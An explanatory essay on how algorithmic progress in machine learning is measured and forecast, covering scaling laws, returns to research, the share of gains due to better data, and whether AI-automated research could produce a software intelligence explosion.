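# Factors that could limit algorithmic progress in machine learning, and how they affect forecasts

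## What algorithmic progress is and how a limit enters a forecast

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods and training data that developers use to build AI systems, so that reaching a given ability takes less computing power. One example is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Another is a better filter for removing useless web pages from training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" because better data may account for most of the improvement, which the word "algorithmic" obscures. "Algorithmic progress" is still the common term, and it includes improvements in data.

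Forecasts of AI depend heavily on how long algorithmic progress continues. Efficiency has been improving severalfold each year, in addition to the gains from buying more chips. If that continues for another decade, very capable systems will arrive sooner than they would through growth in chip supply alone, and developers with modest budgets will be able to copy them soon afterwards. If it fades, AI capabilities will depend mostly on the size of the largest computing clusters.

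### Efficiency gain and effective compute

Researchers count computing power in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train one model. It doesn't include experiment compute, which is the number of FLOP researchers use to test ideas.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^24 FLOP, then finds a method that reaches the same performance with 1×10^24 FLOP. This is a 3× efficiency gain. The developer can use less compute for the same performance, or use the full 3×10^24 FLOP with the new method and get a model that would have taken 9×10^24 FLOP with the old one. That 9×10^24 FLOP is the model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. If a second method gives a further 2× gain and the two methods don't interfere with each other, the accumulated gain is 6×.

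This arithmetic assumes that a new method gives the same gain at every scale. On a graph of ability against training compute, the method would shift the whole line left by a fixed factor. In practice, the gain often varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gain of modern language models over LSTMs is far larger at large training scales than at small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes a constant gain because there was not enough data to test that assumption.

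Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance level chosen as the target. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes an image recognition case in which the estimated time for compute requirements to halve differs by a factor of ten depending on that level. It also separates two comparisons that people often confuse and that can give different answers: how much more compute the 2020 methods need to match a 2024 model, and how much less the 2024 methods need to match a 2020 model. A claim of "3×" is therefore incomplete without the performance level, the scale and the direction of the comparison.

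### The scaling law

The usual measure of a language model's performance is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, so *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as the training of a compressor. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A method that improves only that stage therefore shows no efficiency gain when performance is measured by pretraining loss.

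A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the resources that go into a model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and proposed this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model is trained on. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

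The constants that Hoffmann's team published fit their own data poorly, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the team had rounded the results. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and got a substantially different fit: E ≈ 1.82, A ≈ 482, α ≈ 0.35, B ≈ 2,085 (the original was about 411) and β ≈ 0.37. Hoffmann's team had tested their results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the refitted law, the model's limited size and limited data each add about 0.08 to the floor, E, for a total loss of about 1.97. Doubling both parameters and tokens takes four times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.94, which removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor. A method that made training four times as efficient would lower the loss by the same amount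 with no extra compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) represents progress by replacing N and D in the scaling law with "effective" versions that grow exponentially over time. If better methods make a model behave as though it had twice the parameters and twice the data, its effective compute is four times its actual compute. Progress could instead change the exponents α and β, and the gain would then depend on scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of this kind, which predicted held-out results about as well as their preferred version, so it is unclear from their data which description is right.

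No method can push the loss on a given body of text below E, but this does not make E a limit on AI progress in general. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, and E does not determine how far that compute can fall for a loss of, say, 1.94. E also does not limit what a model learns in later training.

The law is also less reliable than its simple form suggests. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call it arguably the most popular form in use. For four published sets of training runs, they looked for other curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard one. Extended to 300 times the largest run, these curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a target loss that differed by between 14× and 146×. An efficiency gain is a ratio of two such compute figures, so a gain read off a curve far beyond the data is likely to have the same kind of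 error.

Leaving out E makes the fitted exponents much too small, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). Ho and colleagues mostly left it out because they could not estimate it well from their data, but they found that omitting it did not change their estimated rate of progress.

### How research turns into efficiency

The scaling law gives the value of an improvement once someone has it. How fast improvements arrive is another matter, and for that forecasters borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of productivity. In the version that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software, with R for research input, it reads:

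growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

The A and β here are unrelated to those in the scaling law. A is the level of algorithmic efficiency, meaning the total gain so far. R is the research input at a given time, which analysts usually measure by the number of researchers or by spending. The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of people working at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is below 1, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how the difficulty of further progress changes as efficiency rises. If β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. If β is zero, past gains don't affect how much research the next one takes.

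The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, and most arguments about the future of algorithmic progress come down to its value. It has a convenient property. Suppose research input and efficiency both grow at steady percentage rates, g_R and g_A. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant as well, which means that the drag from A^(−β) exactly cancels the push from R^λ. The push grows at the rate λ·g_R and the drag at the rate β·g_A. Therefore:

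λ · g_R = β · g_A, and so r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

If research input doubles every year while efficiency doubles every six months, r is 2. Under steady growth, yearly and cumulative research input double at the same rate, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative input doubles.

Estimating r this way thus requires only two growth rates, which explains the method's popularity. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method and recommend it for rough calculations. It can mislead when λ is small, and can mislead badly when the analyst has counted the wrong input. In their example, progress comes partly from running more experiments, and the computing power for experiments grows faster than the number of researchers, so dividing by the growth in researchers alone makes the estimate of r too high.

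The value r = 1 is a threshold if AI systems take over the research. More efficient AI can do more research on the same chips, so if the stock of chips is fixed and research input is proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). When r is above 1, λ is larger than β and every improvement makes the next one come faster. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI software accelerates progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. When r is below 1, growth slows down. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out this reasoning and its weak point, the assumption that thinking alone drives progress and experiments do not hold it back.

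### Rate limits, ceilings and tied inputs

A constraint on algorithmic progress can enter this picture in three ways, and a forecaster who confuses them will change the wrong number.

A rate limit slows progress but does not cap it, so efficiency reaches any given level later. In a hypothetical example, a thousandfold gain takes about five years if efficiency doubles every six months and about ten if it doubles every year. In the equation, a rate limit can act through θ, λ, β or the growth of R. A lower θ only delays progress, but a lower λ or a higher β also reduces r, which could change the forecast from runaway acceleration to gradual slowing.

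A ceiling caps the total gain from algorithmic progress. Any given ability presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, and once methods come close to that minimum, only more training compute raises effective compute. The idea-production equation has no such cap, so A keeps rising for as long as some research continues. A forecaster has to add the ceiling separately, and recent growth rates are poor evidence of where to put it. Two forecasters could agree about next year and about r, yet expect very different eventual outcomes because one thinks 100× of improvement remains and the other thinks a million-fold does. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats the speed of progress and the total amount of progress before it fizzles out as separate questions.

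With a tied input, algorithmic progress depends on the supply of something else, such as chips. The constraint barely shows in the data while that supply grows quickly. For example, if training compute and efficiency both double every year, effective compute grows 4× a year. This record would look the same whether efficiency rose independently of compute or only because compute grew. But if training compute stopped growing, effective compute would keep doubling every year in the first case and stop growing in the second.

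*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up numbers to show how a measured algorithmic gain can depend partly on larger training runs. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain looks like a little over 3×. But when the company uses its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, its 2025 methods can match the result with 2.5×10^25 FLOP, so the gain is 2.5×. The rest of the apparent gain came from the larger training run and would not occur if the stock of chips were fixed.

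Inputs can also be tied because they are complements, meaning that neither can readily replace the other, so a shortage of one limits what more of the other achieves. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets two conditions for an explosion. AI has to improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find, and research labour has to be able to substitute for research compute. A high r does not help if the second condition fails. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further by making algorithmic progress depend on investment in compute, an assumption that rules out an explosion from software alone. In a forecast of that type, a slowdown in chip supply slows both the growth of training compute and algorithmic progress.

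Most of the candidate constraints mainly take one of these forms. The supply of new ideas is a rate limit, acting through β, though it would become a ceiling if the ideas ran out. Hard-to-specify research goals also limit the rate, because researchers lose time on changes that improve a score but little else. The effort of searching through combinations of methods is another rate limit, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of methods. Experiment compute is a tied input, while the time an experiment takes from start to finish is a rate limit that extra chips may not remove. Data is a tied input where better methods need a continuing supply of good text, practice tasks or output from stronger models. Scale-dependent methods, whose efficiency gain grows with training compute, tie progress to the size of training runs, and methods that suit only certain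 chips tie it to hardware design. Norms and rules against particular methods work most like a ceiling, because they put the gains from those methods out of reach, though people can raise this ceiling by changing the norms or rules.

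## Measured rates of progress and the share due to better data

Researchers infer algorithmic progress from how well models perform and roughly how much compute was used to train them. They attribute to better methods any improvement that the extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that measured inputs do not explain. This remainder includes the effects of everything left unmeasured, so a figure like "3× a year" mixes gains from new model designs with gains from better training data and with errors in the compute estimates.

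### Two ways to estimate the yearly gain

The simpler method tracks the training compute needed to reach a fixed score. The analyst finds each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through those models over time. The slope of the line is the yearly gain. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted separate lines for scores five points apart. The median gain was 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was about 60×.

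The individual lines ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, but training methods did not improve that much in a week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another compute-heavy model, accounted for the whole result, so Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, which makes the median the safer estimate. Within one model family, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies a rate of roughly 40× a year.

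Fixed-score estimates also depend on the chosen score. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%. Old methods may need almost unlimited compute to reach a modern score, so a demanding target makes nearly all the improvement look algorithmic.

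The second method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho and colleagues fitted their scaling law, with its growing "effective" parameters and data, to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The fit gives one doubling time for parameter efficiency, T_N, and another for data efficiency, T_D. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, the growth rates add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

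The resulting doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is growth of about 2.7× a year, which most people round to 3×. This estimate is still the most widely cited, but it covers only pretraining and its data end in 2023.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts 179 models on a single capability scale, C, and relates it to training compute, F:

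C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The team first estimated k within model families whose members share a training recipe, so that b is constant and only compute varies, and found an average of 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly gain is the increase in compute that would have produced the same rise, e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. The estimate of k is the weak point because it is based on twelve models from three Llama families. The yearly gain would be 4× using only the Llama 2 models and 20× using only the Llama 3.1 models.

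Anson Ho, an author of both papers, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and gave a best guess of about 10× a year for all of training.

| Estimate | Method | Coverage | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, later data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
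| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Scher | Fixed score | Mostly pretraining compute, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted) | 2× to 200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Ho | Judgement | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The intervals are not directly comparable, because some describe statistical error within one model of progress, while the two 80% intervals describe a person's uncertainty after weighing all the evidence. Nearly every row is compatible with anything from 2× to 40×. Over five years, 3× a year compounds to about 240×, and 10× a year to 100,000×. For a given growth in research input, moving from 3× to 10× a year also roughly doubles r, the returns to research, because ln 10 is about 2.1 times ln 3.

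The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Developers who are catching up know that the ability is possible, and they can often train on the output of the model they are trying to match. A forecast of the most capable systems needs the rate of progress at the frontier, where no better model exists to learn from. Catch-up rates are useful for predicting how fast abilities spread, but they probably overstate progress at the frontier.

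### Selection bias

In the 2024 statistical model, all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better methods than others, and that each decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how good its methods are.

If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, their models have lower loss because of both the methods and the data. An analyst who has figures only for the data will attribute the whole difference to data. The analyst will then overestimate the effect of more data, attribute too much of the historical improvement to scaling, and underestimate algorithmic progress. If developers with better methods use less data, perhaps because they already lead the market without it, the analyst will overestimate algorithmic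 progress.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results using the real data set sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit gave a rate of 16.5% a year when data set size and the hidden quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact size of the error depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

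There is a hint that selection inflates the measured growth rate in practice. The scaling-law exponent for data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. If selection explained the entire gap, the growth rate would be overstated about ninefold, and 3× a year would shrink to about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons, and Ho's team attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Such a large correction is also hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho converts that improvement into a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

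The Rosetta Stone paper partly avoids this bias by estimating the effect of compute within model families that share a recipe, but this left a very small sample. An experiment in which the researcher sets both the compute and the methods would avoid the bias more cleanly.

### Why gains in post-training are poorly measured

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Few developers publish how much compute post-training takes. Scher mostly had figures for pretraining compute and guessed that post-training added less than 10% for the vast majority of the models, with exceptions such as Grok 4. A benchmark score reflects all of training, so if the compute figure leaves out a stage, the analyst credits the gains from that stage's compute to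 better methods. This error grows as developers use more compute for post-training.

Reasoning models create a further problem because they use more compute on each answer. Scher scored them at their highest effort setting, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from shifting compute from training to use.

Direct estimates are few and weakly supported. Ho lists an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic, published without an explanation, and a one-off gain of roughly 10× from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. Converting a one-off gain into a yearly rate requires knowing how often developers find similar gains. Raising the estimate from 3× for pretraining to 10× for all of training is therefore largely a judgement, and it is the least certain step in the current best guess.

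### How much of the gain is data

At a rate of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that the modest differences in design could explain such a factor, and proposes two other sources: better data, and scale-dependent methods whose gains grew because training runs got larger. Ho also notes that capabilities rose in the year before the article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

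Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that improvements in data explain most of the gains credited to algorithms. The main evidence is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much more closely matched to the abilities that benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Spending on data also suggests that it matters. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers.

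In Millidge's argument, "better" data means data that is better for particular tasks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still beats Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody measures. An efficiency gain from data can therefore be large on the chosen benchmark and absent elsewhere. It may also barely appear in pretraining loss on ordinary text, so data should account for a smaller share of progress in estimates based on loss than in estimates based on benchmarks. Millidge relied more on experience than on measurement, and proposed testing the argument by training old and new model designs on old and new data with compute held fixed.

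In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one open model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public data set. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data sets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to) to UltraFineWeb (pages that a trained classifier selected as likely to improve a model).

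The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipe and data set at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They used the same tokenizer for every model and searched for the best balance between model size and amount of data at each budget. Losses on different data sets are not comparable, so the researchers scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They measured efficiency gains by finding the least compute a newer recipe or data set needed to match the 2019 version's score.

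At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data increased efficiency 12.0×, and six years of better recipes increased it 3.7×. Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is to count doublings. Data contributed about 3.6 doublings and recipes about 1.9, so data accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total.

The yearly rates were 1.51× for data and 1.24× for recipes. When the researchers changed both together, they measured 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. If the gains were independent, the total would be about 44×, the product of 12.0× for data and 3.7× for recipes. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of gain hardly interact, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. The smaller combined total makes that conclusion doubtful for compute savings. Either the gains overlapped or the measurements were noisy. There was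 some noise, since GPT-NeoX, a later recipe, did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget.

The main reason for caution is the experiment's small scale. Its largest budget was 10^19 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 380,000 times as much (3.8×10^24 FLOP). Small models can store little, so they benefit a great deal from careful data selection. A large model can absorb weaker text, and strict filtering may leave it with so little that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Small runs also understate the value of recipes, because much model research aims to keep long training runs stable or fit them into memory, which a run of 10^19 FLOP hardly needs. Both effects would make recipes more important relative to data at the frontier.

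The choice of tests could bias the result in either direction. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes code, patents and medical papers, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the tests used easy questions in everyday English, which draw on little of the material it adds. Harder tests of coding or problem solving would favour different data. The experiment also left out synthetic data, expert demonstrations and all of post-training, where developers now spend heavily on data, so it does not measure the most recent kinds of improvement in data.

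A rougher calculation gives similar proportions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers nanochat, a small open model that costs about $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The essay divides this 600-fold fall in cost into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning to the hardware and 8× from data, though these factors are guesses that fit the total. It separately estimates that core learning algorithms, excluding the transformer, have improved by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. This is close to the 24% a year that the experiment found for recipes.

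Together, these findings are good evidence that data was the larger source of gains for small models on general-knowledge benchmarks. The same claim is plausible for frontier models, but the evidence for it consists of spending figures and comparisons, such as Qwen3 with Llama 2, in which several things changed at once.

### How better data saves compute

Filtering saves compute because less training is done on text that doesn't improve the model. Most of the data sets in the 2026 experiment were different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Better selection from a fixed archive can produce only limited progress, so developers would eventually need to add new material to make further gains from data.

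Synthetic data, which is text that models generate, provides some of that material. It works best where a computer can check the result. For example, a developer can have a model attempt many mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. Microsoft's Phi models are the usual example of small models that gained a lot from synthetic data.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30×, but the figure leaves out the compute used for the teacher. Distillation also does little to advance the frontier of capabilities, since the student mostly learns abilities that the teacher already has.

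Whether to count gains from distillation depends on the forecast. Scher included distilled models because developers who are catching up will use whatever stronger models they can access. The Rosetta Stone team left them out because they wanted to relate a model's own training compute to its ability. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so neither choice can be applied reliably. If stronger models become harder to use as teachers, because access is restricted or because none exist, the catch-up rate should fall even if research goes on as before.

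Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks by reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a shopping website or a software project with automatic tests. The scarce part is often the check on whether the model succeeded. People have to design realistic tasks and write tests that a model can't pass by a trick, which requires experts in specialised fields.

If data accounts for most of the gain, progress depends more on the supply of expert work, checkable tasks and stronger teacher models than on the size of the web. Data of this kind is a tied input, and leaving it out of a forecast makes the estimate of r too high, just as leaving out experiment compute does. If efficiency grows 4× a year while the number of researchers doubles, r appears to be 2. But if the gain came from spending on data, and that spending also grew 4× a year, r is only 1. Millidge thinks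 it plausible that data spending is growing 3× to 4× a year, but does not have the figures to show it.

### Whether data will prevent rapid acceleration

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data will slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it. It first argues that this kind of progress does not require ever more text. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate efficiency gains, which reduce the need for data as well as compute, and experiments can reuse the same data.

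Data quality is a harder problem. Developers have so far improved data by drawing on what people already know, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI systems surpass the best human experts, people can no longer supply better demonstrations, so the systems have to create them. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because it is usually easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it.

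The third concern, coverage, is about new research methods. Today's models understand the transformer through the many tutorials, discussions and code that people wrote about it. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so the next models will understand the new method less well. Developers can make up for this by generating the missing material or by finding training methods that learn from fewer examples, extra work that Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

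Forethought's central claim is that these handicaps apply about equally at every stage. Steps that get progressively shorter still do so if each takes 50% longer. For example, steps of 12, 9 and 6.75 months become 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. In the idea-production equation, this lowers θ but does not change r.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by a third with each step, from 1.5× to 2× to 2.67×, the same steps would take 18 months each and the acceleration would disappear. That would be a rise in β, and it could happen if each generation's work were harder to check than the last. A constant handicap is believable for mathematics and code, which are easy to check, but less so for choosing a research direction, where the only real check may be months of further research. Forethought notes that in many areas developers already buy data close to the level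 of top experts. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small, which would support a constant handicap.

Efficiency gains may not need more text, but if most past gains came from better data, the trend that forecasters extrapolate already includes fast-growing spending on experts and environments. Forethought accepts that forecasts have been too aggressive if improving data becomes much harder, but it expects a modest correction and would be surprised if the intelligence explosion took more than twice as long.

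Forethought is also less confident about the period before an intelligence explosion. It grants that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because models may need practice on most parts of that work if skills from reinforcement learning transfer poorly. The sceptics in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the news site Transformer, concentrate on this stage. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says few people in the world have the expertise to design the tasks, and that rushing the work produces "slop". Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that much of AI research depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, or on studies that nobody has run. Better learning methods alone would not supply this missing data.

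Automation would speed up some of the work of improving data. AI systems can already test many versions of a data filter by training small models and comparing their scores, and a developer automating its own research can record that research as it happens. Most of the remaining disagreement is about data on jobs outside AI labs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording a job for four months would produce about 300 years of experience, enough for a system that learns as efficiently as a person. Reed expects the first round of recordings to fail and repeated attempts to add several years. McIntyre thinks raw recordings are too unstructured for current training methods. The estimate of a few months therefore depends on first developing a more efficient learning method, and Forethought is unsure how much the data efficiency of language models has improved so far.

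## Finding new ideas

A more efficient learning method would have to come from research, and in most fields the same amount of research gradually yields less because researchers use the easy ideas first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of such ideas from language models: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and amount of data. Researchers can make each discovery only once, so the next gain has to come from something less obvious, which takes more people or more failed attempts.

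### Evidence from other fields

The best-known evidence comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage growth each researcher produces. They found falling productivity everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Their standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

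Even so, r, the returns to research, is high for chips. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same roughly 45 years, density doubled about every two years, or about 22 times, so r is about 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar figures for the cost of computing, about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though it notes that both may be too high. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom's team found an r of only about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but extra research effort produced far more progress in chips.

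Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary from an economic policy think tank, accepts that they are getting harder to find under the specification Bloom's team chose, but questions why that should be the benchmark. The specification measures progress in percentages, so going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts the same as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. If progress means the number of transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more than in the 1970s.

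AI forecasters can mostly accept this objection and keep measuring progress in percentages, because they want to know how long efficiency will keep multiplying. But the objection does expose a problem with r, which depends on how the analyst measures progress. If one measure of efficiency is the square of another, it grows twice as fast in percentage terms, so the same history gives twice the r. The threshold at r = 1 has its special meaning only if doubling the measure also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do.

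### What happens if research stops growing

Suppose efficiency is growing 3× a year when research input, R, stops growing. Let β and λ both be 1, so that r is 1. The idea-production equation is then:

growth rate of A = θ · R / A

Multiplying both sides by A turns the left side into the absolute increase in efficiency per year. The right side becomes θ · R, which is constant because R is frozen. Efficiency therefore rises in a straight line. Growth of 3× a year is a continuous rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, so if efficiency starts at 1:

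A(t) = 1 + 1.10 · t

After three years efficiency is about 4.3×, while the old trend would have given 27×.

The slowdown is gradual because researchers still add the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, but that amount is a smaller share of a growing total. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of 2.1 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.3 in the third. After three months it would be 1.27× its starting level, compared with 1.32× on the old trend, and no published measurement of algorithmic progress is precise enough to tell these apart.

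With a higher r, the same freeze does less damage. If λ stays at 1, efficiency after t years is (1 + 1.10 · t/r)^r, which gives these results:

| r | Efficiency after 3 years, research frozen | After 10 years, research frozen | Research growth needed to keep 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8× | 4.8× | 9× a year |
| 1 | 4.3× | 12× | 3× a year |
| 2 | 7.0× | 42× | 1.7× a year |
| 4 | 11× | about 200× | 1.3× a year |
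| No slowdown | 27× | about 59,000× | none |

Even at r = 4, if research effort stayed constant for ten years, the gain would be less than a hundredth of what the trend would have given. With a high r, growth in research effort produces more progress, but staying on trend still requires that growth.

If AI systems do the research, research input grows along with efficiency. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (an r of about 0.6), successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If it needs only 1.5 times as many (an r of about 1.7), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates.

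Efficiency could rise quickly even if progress were slowing. If efficiency initially doubled in a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but Forethought calculates that efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each change improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Epoch AI measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. In most other fields, analysts have had to count papers or their authors.

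| Field | Research input | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | Range includes 1 | Epoch AI, listed by Forethought |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90%) | Epoch AI, listed by Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | Authors | 1.6 | Range includes 1 | Epoch AI, listed by Forethought |
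| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.5 | Range includes 1 | Epoch AI, listed by Forethought |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later produced new estimates of r for Epoch AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models had the highest value, with a 90% interval of about 1.1 to 3.2. This estimate is the strongest published evidence that r is above 1 for the systems forecasters care about most.

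But the advantage disappeared when Ho and Whitfill measured research input using OpenAI's staff and computing power from late 2022 to 2025 instead of counting papers. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 (about 2.3× a year) and compute at 1.3 (about 3.7× a year). They gave compute a weight of 0.67, its estimated share of research spending, so combined input grew at about 1.15. Efficiency grew at about 1.1, which makes r about 0.95, half the value they got for the same technology by counting papers.

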